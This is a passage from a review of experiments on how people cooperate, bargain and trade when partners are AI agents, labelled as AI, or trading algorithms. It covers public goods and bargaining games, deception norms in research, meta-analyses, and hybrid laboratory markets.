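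Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that contributions to the public good would fall, because people would expect AI to recommend selfish choices. Average contributions did fall, from 9.53 tokens to 7.39, or 22%. (They report 29%, which uses the lower figure as the base.) They also predicted that effort in the weakest-link game would rise, because a clever adviser should notice that high effort benefits everyone. Instead, average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4, or 18%.

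Participants reported feeling less close to members who might use AI, and expected less effort from them in the weakest-link game. To see what advice a member might get, the researchers gave the tasks to two chatbots 100 times each. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero hours in 81 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended the full 20 hours in 95. Participants who didn't know which chatbot others were using, if any, had good reason to be unsure how much effort to expect, and in this game even a small doubt about one member can make high effort a poor choice.

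The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Both gaps are just under two standard errors, and the preregistered test for contributions was one-sided, so a two-sided test would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Closeness was measured after the decisions, so it can't show that distance caused the fall. The treatment also combined uncertainty about whether others would use AI with beliefs about what AI would advise.

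### The cost of an AI label

The largest of these experiments, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), labelled some of its human participants as AI. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could close a deal by staying on the same split for ten seconds. Each point was worth 25.5p at first, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label. Each group played ten rounds, and the final sample contained 2,234 people from 776 groups.

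All of the players were people, so any systematic difference must have come from the labels alone. In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned an average of 72.5p per round and players shown as human earned 87.9p, a gap of about 18%. Opening offers to AI-labelled players were about 0.7 points lower. AI-labelled players were in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players. Exclusion accounted for 29% of the earnings gap and smaller shares within deals for 71%, so a check on who gets into deals would miss most of it. By contrast, an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure found that women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out of deals.

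The 18% figure overstates how much the label cost the AI-labelled players, because it also includes the human-labelled players' gain. Players in all-human groups averaged 80.5p. In mixed groups, AI-labelled players earned 8p less than that (about 10%), while human-labelled players earned about 7p more. Groups in which everyone had an AI label still averaged 76.8p. The label affected how players split the money more than it affected the total.

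Some groups read that an AI player acted independently, and others read that it decided on behalf of a person. The researchers expected the penalty to shrink when the AI acted for a person, but the gap was 16.0p for the independent AI and 14.8p for the one acting for a person. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between the two.

By contrast, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found almost no label effect. In their public goods game, three people and one bot each received 100 tokens per round for ten rounds. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. About half of the groups saw the bot labelled as an AI, and the rest saw it labelled as a human. Among 236 participants, contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the labels, and a test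 ruled out a difference larger than 5 tokens in either direction.

This null result is fairly informative, because an 18% drop from the average contribution of around 40 tokens would have been about 7 tokens, outside the 5-token margin. However, the researchers chose that margin after preregistration. The true uncertainty is also probably greater, because their model allows for differences between participants but not between groups, and people in the same group affect one another.

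The results most likely differ because players can single out the AI in the bargaining game but not in the public goods game. In the bargaining game, a proposer can offer the AI player 2 points and the human player 4. In the public goods game, every contributed token returns 0.375 tokens to each of the four members, so anyone who holds back to spite the AI hurts two humans just as much. Participants in that game also saw only the group's total, so they never learned what the AI had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues give this as their main explanation, but neither experiment varied it, so it remains a hypothesis.

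They also suggest that people react less strongly to the AI when most of the group is human. The bargaining data are evidence against this as a general rule, because the gap was larger when humans were in the majority (22.3p) than when AI labels were (11.7p).

The Bonn experiment also used a public goods game, but contributions fell. Its participants decided only once, without seeing any results, so they could rely only on their beliefs about the others. In Mutzner and colleagues' repeated game, people could see the group's total each round, and that total predicted their contributions, while the label didn't. Under the Bonn message, several group members could also have been using AI, whereas Mutzner and colleagues labelled only one. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

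### Imagined situations

Instead of games, other researchers use vignettes, such as the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo and colleagues asked people whether they would trust an algorithm or a human with various tasks. People trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective.

The main weakness of such scenario studies, as Alekseev and Strobel note, is that participants' choices have no consequences. Participants can say they would prefer a human doctor without giving anything up. In a real clinic, that preference might mean waiting three more weeks, and some of them would drop it. Langer and Landers, who reviewed research on people affected by automated decisions, complained in 2021 that the field relied too heavily on scenarios.

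Some questions can only be studied with hypothetical scenarios, which is the usual defence of the method. This is true of the Moral Machine, and of how voters would respond if a country's labour market were automated. The defence justifies running a scenario study, but it doesn't make the answers better at predicting behaviour. It also covers fewer studies than it might seem to, since researchers can test trust in algorithms by letting people choose between real advisers and paying them for accuracy. Castelo and colleagues added online field studies to their questionnaires.

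A better defence of questions about labels comes from Chugunova and Sele, who observe in a review of several disciplines that the details of the AI often affect people's behaviour less than the mere idea of dealing with one. If so, a description captures much of what matters. Experiments in which AI is only a label can also have real stakes, unlike scenarios. The bargaining experiment used no AI, but its participants could earn up to £3.06 depending on how they treated the players shown as AI.

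### The rule against deception

Researchers running a scenario study don't need to lie, since participants know that the situation is imaginary. Those running experiments with real payments may be tempted to, but economists enforce a norm against deception, and some of their journals reject a deceptive study without sending it for review. Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, gives two reasons for the norm. Participants who suspect a trick behave differently, which undermines the result. They also carry the suspicion into later studies, so one team's lie damages other teams' data. That harm is greater now that many researchers recruit from the same online panels, whose members take part in many studies.

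The norm concerns false statements. Researchers may still leave things out, and they have to, because participants who knew about every version of an experiment would react to the comparison itself. Psychology and research on human-computer interaction have no such norm. Collins describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which the "AI" that recognised ingredients in photographs of meals was a set of answers the researchers had written, 75% of them correct, to control the type and frequency of errors. In a 2022 study, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate when its accuracy on the test data was 66.5%.

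The experiments in this section divide as follows:

| Study | What participants read | Who the others were | Statements true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz and Houf | the type or possible types of opponent, or nothing | a person or a trained agent | yes |
| Farjam and Kirchkamp | an algorithm may be trading | people only, in the markets compared | yes |
| Atella-Suri and Kube | other members may use AI | people, some free to use AI | yes |
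| Godazgar and colleagues | this player is an AI | people only | no |
| Mutzner and colleagues | the fourth player is a human, or an AI | two people and a bot | no |

In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, the fourth player was always a bot, so the human label was false. The "AI" label was also an overstatement, because the bot followed a fixed rule.

Truthful designs can cost more because researchers may have to run an extra version to make what they tell participants true. Farjam and Kirchkamp ran version C, with 72 men in 12 markets, only to make the message in version B true. At the intended average of €11 each, that is about €800 in payments for data they didn't need. Atella-Suri and Kube added their third version, with 80 participants, for the same reason.

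They also restrict what a researcher can ask. Researchers in both of those experiments could tell participants only that AI might be involved, so they measured the effect of that possibility. To tell participants that a specific player is definitely an AI, as Godazgar and colleagues did, a truthful researcher needs a working program. The researcher can attribute the result to the label only if the program plays as a person would. The auction team avoided that requirement by crossing descriptions with opponents, but they had to collect human play and train the agents before most of the sessions could run, so they couldn't assign people at random across the whole study.

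Deception doesn't seem to have ruined the other two experiments. At the end, 9.2% of the bargainers said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI, and 18.6% of the public goods players said they had doubted the description of their group. Dropping the doubters from the public goods data left the label effect statistically insignificant. These percentages probably understate suspicion, since people who have just finished a paid study may not want to admit they saw through it.

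Participants may also disbelieve truthful instructions. In the auction, 61.4% of those correctly told that their opponent was human still guessed afterwards that it had been an AI, although a correct guess earned them 15p. Past deception on the panel may have taught some of them to distrust instructions. Others may have thought that a stranger who kept raising a losing bid must be a machine.

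## Laboratory games against a working program

Most experiments with a program that makes real choices compare a session against people with a session against the program, so their results can mix the effect of information with the effect of the opponent. Three reviews have covered large numbers of these experiments and reach different conclusions about how much people's behaviour differs between the two.

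### Three reviews and their disagreement

March concluded from his 90 studies that people often behave differently when programs replace human opponents. They generally become more selfish and more rational, meaning that they choose what earns them the most money. They often learn to exploit programs, including ones that react to their choices and that they know little about. He also concluded that some programs beat people. In a 2010 market game by Duersch and colleagues, participants earned more than several programs that learned from past play, but not more than one that simply imitated.

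Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments in fields ranging from marketing to neuroscience. They found that people respond to machines with less emotion and less social concern than they do to other people. In one experiment, people shared less with automated partners in dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, and felt less guilty about exploiting them. In another, people who delegated a task to an algorithm enjoyed good results less, and were less angry about bad ones, than people who delegated to a person.

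Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) averaged numerical results across studies in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They found 162 eligible studies, of which 146 yielded 468 usable effect sizes. Each effect size is the gap between people's responses to a program and to a person, measured in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be combined. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

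| Response | Average gap (program minus person) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic play in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

People were clearly less generous towards programs, but there was no clear difference in how much they trusted them or how they played strategic games. A Bayesian analysis found evidence of no difference in either. The data on strategic play were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, and the data on trusting behaviour were about 13 times as likely.

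Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each team included. Zhou and colleagues accepted only studies in which the program performed as well as the human partner and behaved the same way, though its voice and appearance could differ. Many of the programs in the studies March included played nothing like a person. Someone who spots a program's fixed pattern and profits from it looks selfish and rational, but might do the same to a human who played that way. March's findings on exploitation therefore partly reflect how the programs played, an effect that Zhou and colleagues' matching largely removes.

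March also excluded experiments that deceived participants. Zhou and colleagues accepted studies that match a program to a human partner by having the program play both parts and telling half of the participants that it is a person. So each review contains some studies that the other's rules exclude.

Zhou and colleagues considered only pairs, which excludes the four-player public goods games behind one of March's most consistent findings. They also separate prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game, from strategic play, in which each player must consider what the other will do, whatever the motive. March's phrase "more selfish" covers both. Someone who cares less about fairness towards a program might both offer it less and accept less from it, so averaging the two choices could hide the change.

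None of the studies in the meta-analysis used generative AI. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and the generative-AI studies they found did not meet their inclusion criteria. The newer experiments are therefore separate evidence.

### A formula for disliking unequal pay

Economists often explain both generosity and the rejection of low offers with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It gives the value that a person places on an outcome:

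value = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's payment and y is the other player's. The second term applies only when the other player gets more, and α measures how much the person minds this. The third applies only when the person gets more, and β measures how much they mind that. A purely selfish person has α = β = 0.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game has α = 1 and a human proposer offers $30 out of $100. The proposer would keep $70, which is $40 more than the responder gets, so accepting is worth 30 − 1 × 40 = −10. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects. In general, a responder accepts an offer s below $50 only if s is at least 100α / (1 + 2α), which is $33.33 when α = 1. The students described earlier, who wanted at least $34.90 on average, behaved like people with an α of about 1.2.

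Suppose instead that a program makes the $30 offer and nobody receives the program's $70. No person gets more than the responder, so the comparison terms drop out. Accepting is worth 30, and the same responder would accept even $1.

If the $70 instead goes to a person who had no part in the offer, that person ends up $40 ahead of the responder. The formula depends only on who ends up with what, so accepting is again worth −10 and the responder should reject, as with a human proposer.

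Proposers' offers depend partly on β, their dislike of being ahead. Offering one more dollar costs the proposer a dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two, which a proposer with β = 0.3 values at only 60 cents. That proposer therefore offers as little as the responder will accept. Only someone with β above 0.5 would choose an equal split even if the responder would accept less. Offers to a program should therefore depend mostly on what people think it will accept.

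### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, test these predictions with a longer game than the ultimatum game. Two players divide 100 points in up to three stages. Player 1 makes an offer. If player 2 rejects it, player 2 makes a counteroffer, and if player 1 rejects that, player 1 makes a final offer. With each new stage, player 1's points shrink to 60% of their previous value and player 2's to 40%.

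Working backwards shows what two selfish players would do:

1. In stage 3, player 1 can keep almost all 100 points, which are by then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
2. In stage 2, player 2 must therefore offer player 1 60 points, since 0.6 × 60 = 36. Player 2 keeps 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
3. In stage 1, player 1 needs to offer only 16, and player 2 accepts.

The researchers recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka and put 26 in each of three versions of a bargaining game. In the first, people bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4, and the instructions said its points would not count towards anyone's payment. In the third, they also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could determine what another participant earned. Everyone played ten rounds, with roles drawn at random in each, and one round counted for payment.

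| | Human partner | GPT-5.4, nobody paid | GPT-5.4, a person may be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

Almost nobody offered as little as 16. People offered the program about 3.5 points less than they offered a person, and their average offer to the program was the same whether or not a person might receive its points. The formula can account for this lack of difference. If most people have a β below 0.5, they offer what they think the program will accept, and GPT-5.4 accepted about four in five of the unequal offers in both versions. Fu and colleagues attribute the result to the first mover's strong position, which may leave little room for generosity.

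The formula predicts responders' choices less accurately. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. Rejecting this offer could not earn anyone more money, because a player 2 who kept all 100 points in stage 2 would get only 0.4 × 100 = 40. When nobody received the program's points, no other person came out ahead, so the formula predicts that everyone accepts. Yet people rejected 18 of the program's 130 offers. Some may have compared the offer with an equal split regardless of where the rest went, and others may have misunderstood how quickly their points would shrink.

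The formula predicts that rejections would become more common in the third version, where a person could receive the program's larger share. Instead, they almost disappeared, with responders rejecting only 3 of the 126 offers below 50. Fu and colleagues suggest that responders didn't want to take money from someone who had not made the offer. The formula can't capture this because it doesn't include concern for what another person earns even when that person is ahead, or distinguish the player who made the offer from the person who profits from it.

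The payment rule allows another explanation. To avoid prompting people to be generous, the researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI agent's earnings, and not that a rejection could cost another participant money. Half of the time, participants received the earnings of an agent that had played against somebody else. Someone who thought they might be paid the points of the agent they were playing against would have had a selfish reason to accept. Most participants seemed to understand the rule when asked later, but many said it had not strongly affected their decisions.

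The samples are also small, with only 26 people in each group. The test of the increase from 86.0% to 97.6% treats every response as independent, but each person gave several, and a few stubborn bargainers could account for many of the 18 rejections.

The similar acceptance rates for human and AI offers should also be interpreted with care, because people's offers varied while the program's hardly did. In the last five rounds, people became less willing to accept unequal offers from humans than from the program. Fu and colleagues think that experience may have led participants to see a person's low offer as deliberate. People who bargained with the program also reported less anger and disappointment afterwards. By contrast, Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable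 offers from humans.

### Who receives the program's earnings

Von Schenk and colleagues read the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that participants in 132 of them weren't told what happened to the program's earnings. In another 14, participants were told that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. In the remaining nine, they were told that a person received it, who was the programmer in two studies and someone uninvolved in seven.

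Their own experiment tested whether this matters, using the five machine versions and the human control described at the start of this reference. Besides the dictator game, it included a game in which the other player moved first and could either settle the payments or leave the choice to the participant. Taking both games together, people chose the more generous split at these rates:

| Who received the other player's earnings | Generous choices |
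|---|---|
| A human partner | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person behind the machine | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Not stated | 14.5% |
| The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |

The rate was 20.5 points lower with a machine that earned for nobody than with a human partner. Replacing the human partner with a machine that earned for an uninvolved person accounts for 5.6 of those points. Removing that beneficiary accounts for the other 15 or so, nearly three-quarters of the difference. Whether the beneficiary had earned the money by writing the program mattered little.

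People who read nothing about the machine's earnings behaved almost exactly like those who read that the machine kept them. From a follow-up survey of 150 people, von Schenk and colleagues concluded that people adopt whichever belief about the earnings suits them. A participant who wants to keep the money can assume that no one else loses by it. Most of the literature therefore measures how people treat a program with no known owner.

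### When ChatGPT decides for another person

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which ChatGPT always acted for a human player. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games and 647 judged decisions afterwards. In each game, an early-2023 version of ChatGPT supported one player. If it took over, it chose for that player, and both people received the resulting money.

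In the stag hunt, each player gets 8 units if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best by cooperating if the partner cooperates, so the only reason not to cooperate is doubt that the partner will. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

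People treated the partner worse in all five games when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding.

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination: chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
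| Ultimatum game: offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

A real person gained or lost by every choice, so a missing beneficiary can't explain these gaps. This fits the smaller part of the fall that von Schenk and colleagues measured, and the label-only bargaining experiment, in which an AI that acted for a person fared little better than an independent one. Weaker concern for fairness can't fully explain the gaps either, because the planet game involves no conflict of interest. Coordination broke down there only because people were less sure what ChatGPT would pick.

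These results are compatible with part of the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues. The seven-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is within the meta-analysis's interval for strategic play. An experiment with a few dozen people would usually be too small to detect a gap of that size. The gap in trust is about 0.26 standard deviations, which is outside the interval for trusting behaviour. One reason may be that the studies in the meta-analysis matched the program's performance to a person's, whereas ChatGPT played differently from most participants.

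Because of how ChatGPT played, treating it worse did not always leave people worse off. It cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the ultimatum game, it made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. The average payoff in these three games was therefore higher with ChatGPT than without it. In the coordination game the average fell, because ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular planet. People's caution in the trust game was justified, since ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little.

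In another version, the supported player could secretly hand decisions to ChatGPT. Participants facing that player did not know who had decided, and they gave one answer that applied either way. They behaved much as people did towards a known human, scoring 0.71 on an index of how much people's choices contribute to payoffs, against 0.69 for choices directed at a human and 0.65 for choices directed at ChatGPT. They expected others to delegate, so the result wasn't due to a belief that secret delegation was rare. Supported players handed over 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly, compared with 38% when the partner would know.

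Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are in doubt act as if they face a human. But the two versions of the experiment also differed in how many answers each participant gave. When the use of AI was visible, participants answered once for a human partner and once for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to make the answers differ. When it was hidden, they answered only once. The result also contrasts with the Bonn experiment described earlier, in which contributions and effort fell when other group members might have used AI. The Bonn participants played in groups of four with people who might consult a chatbot, whereas in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment a chatbot might replace the other person.

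Hidden delegation would be hard to detect from choices alone. When the 647 judges saw a human decision beside one by ChatGPT, they identified the AI better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they could also read a written justification for each decision, they did better than chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's justifications were more technical and often referred to expected payoffs.

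The researchers also tried to make ChatGPT better represent the participant it played for. Before the games, some participants answered seven either-or questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and the researchers told ChatGPT to play as a person with those preferences. Personalizing ChatGPT this way did not lead the participants' partners to treat it better.

### Exploiting a program that is expected to cooperate

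People may cooperate less with a program because they expect it to defect, or because they feel less bad about exploiting it. Choices alone can't separate these reasons, so researchers also ask participants what they expect the other player to do.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, Jurgis Karpus and others, 2021) reported nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with a human or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to cooperate but cooperated less with it than with a human, which is evidence against simple mistrust. Dvorak and colleagues did find some mistrust, since their participants expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person. Mistrust and a willingness to exploit AI may therefore both play a part.

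Repetition also seems to affect how readily people cooperate with a program. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) studied prisoner's dilemmas played once and others repeated for a fixed number of rounds. Their artificial agent acted like a human and on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with it as with another person in the single games, but less likely in the repeated ones.

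Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared each choice with what the same participant expected the partner to do. Participants more often defected against a partner they expected to cooperate when that partner was the agent, even though a person stood to lose by it. The absence of a gap in the single games does not necessarily conflict with the seven-point gap that Dvorak and colleagues found, because a difference that small is easy to miss in a laboratory session of ordinary size.

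Older experiments show that repeated play against programs can also raise cooperation. March describes a 1993 study by James Andreoni and John Miller in which participants knew they might meet a program that played tit-for-tat. When the chance was 50%, people cooperated more than in sessions without programs. The likely reason is that, while rounds remain, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner might be a program that answers cooperation with cooperation. Even two selfish people may then cooperate for a while, each hoping to be mistaken for the program or to benefit from playing against it.

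So what people know about the program's strategy may matter as much as the fact that it is a program. Conversation may also help people cooperate with a program. In the repeated game described at the start of this reference, Anwar and Georgalos let 126 people chat with GPT-5.2 and found high cooperation. But their human comparison came from a separate 2024 experiment with 108 people, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether their partner was a human or a program.

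### Fair agents and the effect of disclosure

Unconditional kindness doesn't seem to earn a program equal treatment. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, compared three personalities in a preregistered experiment with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time, and the two players exchanged four messages before choosing. The partner was a person or one of three agents that ran on GPT-4. The agents had the same instructions for reasoning about the game but different personas:

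- The cooperative agent aimed to help the human player.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own score.
- The fair agent weighed its own interest against the joint interest and slightly favoured its own.

Students cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with other students. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent and about one standard deviation less with the selfish one. The pattern was the same in a separate set of sessions where the instructions said only that partners were "intelligent machines or humans".

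In the messages, all three agents often reached agreements to cooperate, but these were not binding. The cooperative agent never broke one, the fair agent broke 9.6% and the selfish agent about 72%. Students broke 68% of their agreements with the cooperative agent and 57% with the fair one, compared with 45% of their agreements with each other. Students exploited the fair agent more than they exploited people, but they also reached agreements with it more often, which roughly offset this.

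Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agent succeeded partly because it sometimes withdrew its cooperation, as people do. Across the three agents, students cooperated most with partners that broke a few promises and least with partners that broke many. But the researchers randomly assigned personas, not rates of promise-breaking, and the agents also wrote different messages, so this pattern can't show that an occasional broken promise causes cooperation. Students' beliefs about one another may also explain the fair agent's success. Those who played the fair agent estimated that 54% of other students' choices were cooperative, against 37% among those who played humans, and that estimate was the strongest predictor of a student's own behaviour.

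The gap also may not have closed completely. With 144 students per version, the estimated difference of −0.11 standard deviations has a 95% interval of roughly −0.34 to +0.12, which includes a modest penalty. All of the students lived in China, and the size of the gap differs between countries.

The result conflicts less than it seems to with the 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, described earlier, in which disclosing that bots were machines removed their advantage over human partners. Wang's fair agent only matched human partners, whether or not students knew that it was a machine, so it had no advantage to lose. Moreover, the 2019 pairs played together repeatedly, so a bot could reward and punish its partner, whereas Wang's students changed partners after every game.

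### Expecting a language model to reason well

In all of these games, players' choices reflect both their beliefs about a program and their feelings about sharing money with it. Feelings matter less in the beauty contest, which is named after a comparison between investing and guessing which faces other people will find prettiest. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins a prize. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be near 33. But if everyone reasons that far, the best guess is near 22, and so on down to 0. A player's guess therefore depends on how many steps of this reasoning they expect the others to take.

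Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play this game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and then against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average number chosen fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models, and half the students chose a lower number against the models. Most of the change came from students who switched to 0, and most of those had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks.

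The students who chose 0 explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Expecting cooperation is a reason to choose 0 because players who tie share the prize, so three players who all choose 0 get £1 each.

Both models actually chose 50, as a player who did no strategic reasoning might. The students misjudged their opponents but lost nothing by it, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50. A student who chose 23 made the average 41 and the target about 27, which is far closer to 23 than to 50. A student who chose 0 made the target about 22, which is still closer to 0 than to 50. The students therefore couldn't have learned from losses, and the researchers revealed no results until the end anyway.

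Students chose before they could see what the models had done, so the drop can't be a reaction to the models' play. But practice may explain part of it. Every student faced the models only after playing six versions of the contest against other people and predicting what others would choose, and that much thought about the game may have led some of them towards 0 whoever they faced next. Reversing the order for half of the students would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of facing models.

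## Laboratory markets with trading and pricing algorithms

In a hybrid market, people and algorithmic agents both trade or set prices. If the price changes when an agent joins, researchers have to work out how much of the change came from the agent's own orders and how much from people's reactions to it.

### Measuring a bubble

In a laboratory asset market, anyone can calculate the asset's fundamental value and tell whether its price is too high, which nobody knows for certain on a stock exchange. *Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, used a standard version of this market, in which students, eight in almost every session, traded a stock for 15 periods. At the end of each period, every unit paid a dividend of $0, $0.25, $0.50 or $1.25 in experimental dollars, all equally likely. The average dividend was $0.50, so a unit was worth $7.50 in the first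 period and $0.50 less in each later period.

The researchers measured mispricing as the average gap between trading prices and this fundamental value. In the fifth period, a unit is worth $5.50. If three trades are made at $7, $8 and $9, the gaps are $1.50, $2.50 and $3.50, so mispricing is $2.50. A bubble is a run of periods with large positive gaps.

When mispricing is measured as the average gap between a stock's price and its value, overpricing and underpricing cancel out. If the stock is worth $5.50, one trade at $4.50 and another at $6.50 give a mispricing of zero. Researchers who want to count both as errors average the absolute gaps instead. Overpricing moves money from buyers to sellers but doesn't change the total, because the stock pays the same dividends whatever its price.

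### Trading programs written by researchers

Most of the hybrid-market experiments in the survey by Bao and colleagues use a simpler market that does not produce bubbles. The experimenter tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what it costs them. If a buyer values a unit at $10 and a seller's cost is $4, a trade creates a gain of $6, and the price only determines how they split it. A market is fully efficient if traders realise all possible gains.

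In 1993, Gode and Sunder filled a laboratory market with programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The programs achieved 99% of the possible gains from trade, about the same as people. The market's rules produced most of this efficiency, so high efficiency is weak evidence that the traders are clever.

Earnings and price movements depend on the program. In 2001, Das and colleagues ran markets with six people and six programs. In some markets, the programs adjusted their profit margins according to whether their orders led to trades. In others, they estimated from recent orders how likely other traders were to accept each price and chose the price with the highest expected profit. Prices settled more slowly than in all-human or all-program markets, and people earned about 20% less than the programs. But when Peng and colleagues tested fast margin-adjusting programs in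 2020, people did worse than the programs in only one of the market structures and better in the rest.

Speed is one reason the results vary. In a 2007 experiment by Gjerstad, programs that submitted new orders less often earned more than faster ones with the same trading rule, because submitting too often moved the price against the program. The size of the market may matter too. In 2010, Feldman and Friedman found that people made prices less stable in markets with five people and five programs, but not in markets with 25 or more programs. The programs usually earned more than people, though people sometimes did better during a crash.

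Researchers have also used trading programs to study why people create bubbles. In a 2017 experiment by Akiyama and colleagues, some participants traded with five other people, while others traded with five programs that they knew would always trade at the fundamental value. The second group therefore had no uncertainty about what the other traders would do. Comparing the groups suggested that this uncertainty explains part of the mispricing in all-human markets.

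Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) ran two markets for assets with perfectly correlated payoffs and added programs that exploited any difference between the two prices. The programs brought the prices closer together. If a unit costs $5 in one market and $6 in the other, a program buys in the first and sells in the second, which pushes the lower price up and the higher price down. The gap therefore narrows even if no person changes how they trade. The prices don't necessarily become more accurate, because both could settle at $9 when the assets are worth $5.

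Angerer and colleagues also told some groups that a program might take part and then ran the market without one. According to Asparouhova and colleagues, this announcement did not affect the quality of prices, so the convergence probably came from the programs' trades rather than from people's expectations. But when Grossklags and Schmidt ran an arbitrage program in 2006 without telling participants, prices were further from the fundamental value than in markets without the program.

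### Trading robots that participants control

Asparouhova and colleagues let students launch simple robots while still trading by hand, whereas in all of the experiments above the researcher decided what the programs did. A "maker" robot kept an order in the market to buy or sell at the student's chosen price and replaced it whenever somebody accepted it. A "taker" robot accepted any offer that met the student's price.

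The researchers expected robots to reduce mispricing, because choosing a robot forces a trader to plan ahead. They expected this to work best when traders could not change their minds, so they tested three versions. In the first, students could stop and replace robots freely. In the second, they could not stop a robot once it was running. The third kept that restriction and also penalised students who didn't launch a robot in time.

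Students used the robots heavily, and between two-thirds and four-fifths of all trades involved one. Yet bubbles were as large and as frequent as in sessions with only manual trading. In early periods, the bid–ask spread (the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller asks) was also wider, and sudden price crashes and surges were more common.

The robots had no estimate of what the stock was worth. A student who believed that the price would keep rising could set a robot to buy at $9 when a unit was worth $5, and the robot would keep buying until the student stopped it or ran out of cash. The experiment therefore tested the effect of automating people's orders, not of adding a trader that knows the fundamental value. Everyone in the robot sessions also knew that others might be using robots. Farjam and Kirchkamp found that such an expectation alone made bubbles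 smaller, but any such effect was not enough to reduce them here.

The comparison includes only four manual sessions, all at Monash University in September 2017. Nine of the 13 robot sessions took place in 2022 and 2023, and the other four at the University of Melbourne, so some differences could be due to the date or university. However, the manual sessions gave much the same results as many earlier studies.

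Students who combined robots with manual trading earned more than the others. Since the total payout didn't depend on prices, their extra earnings came from other traders, and students would not all earn more if everyone traded this way. Students also chose how to trade, so perhaps the better traders were more likely to combine the two methods.

### What a firm gains and loses by undercutting

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, ran a price-setting game with three firms that each charged either 100 or 60. Production cost nothing. In every round, 24 computerised customers each bought one unit from the cheapest firm, and firms with the same lowest price shared the customers equally. A firm's profit was as follows:

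| Own price | Both rivals charge 100 | One rival charges 100, one 60 | Both rivals charge 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1,440 | 720 | 480 |

If all three firms charge 100, a firm that cuts its price to 60 earns 1,440 instead of 800, a gain of 640. But if its rivals respond by charging 60 for the rest of the match, the firm earns 480 instead of 800 in each later round, a loss of 320 per round.

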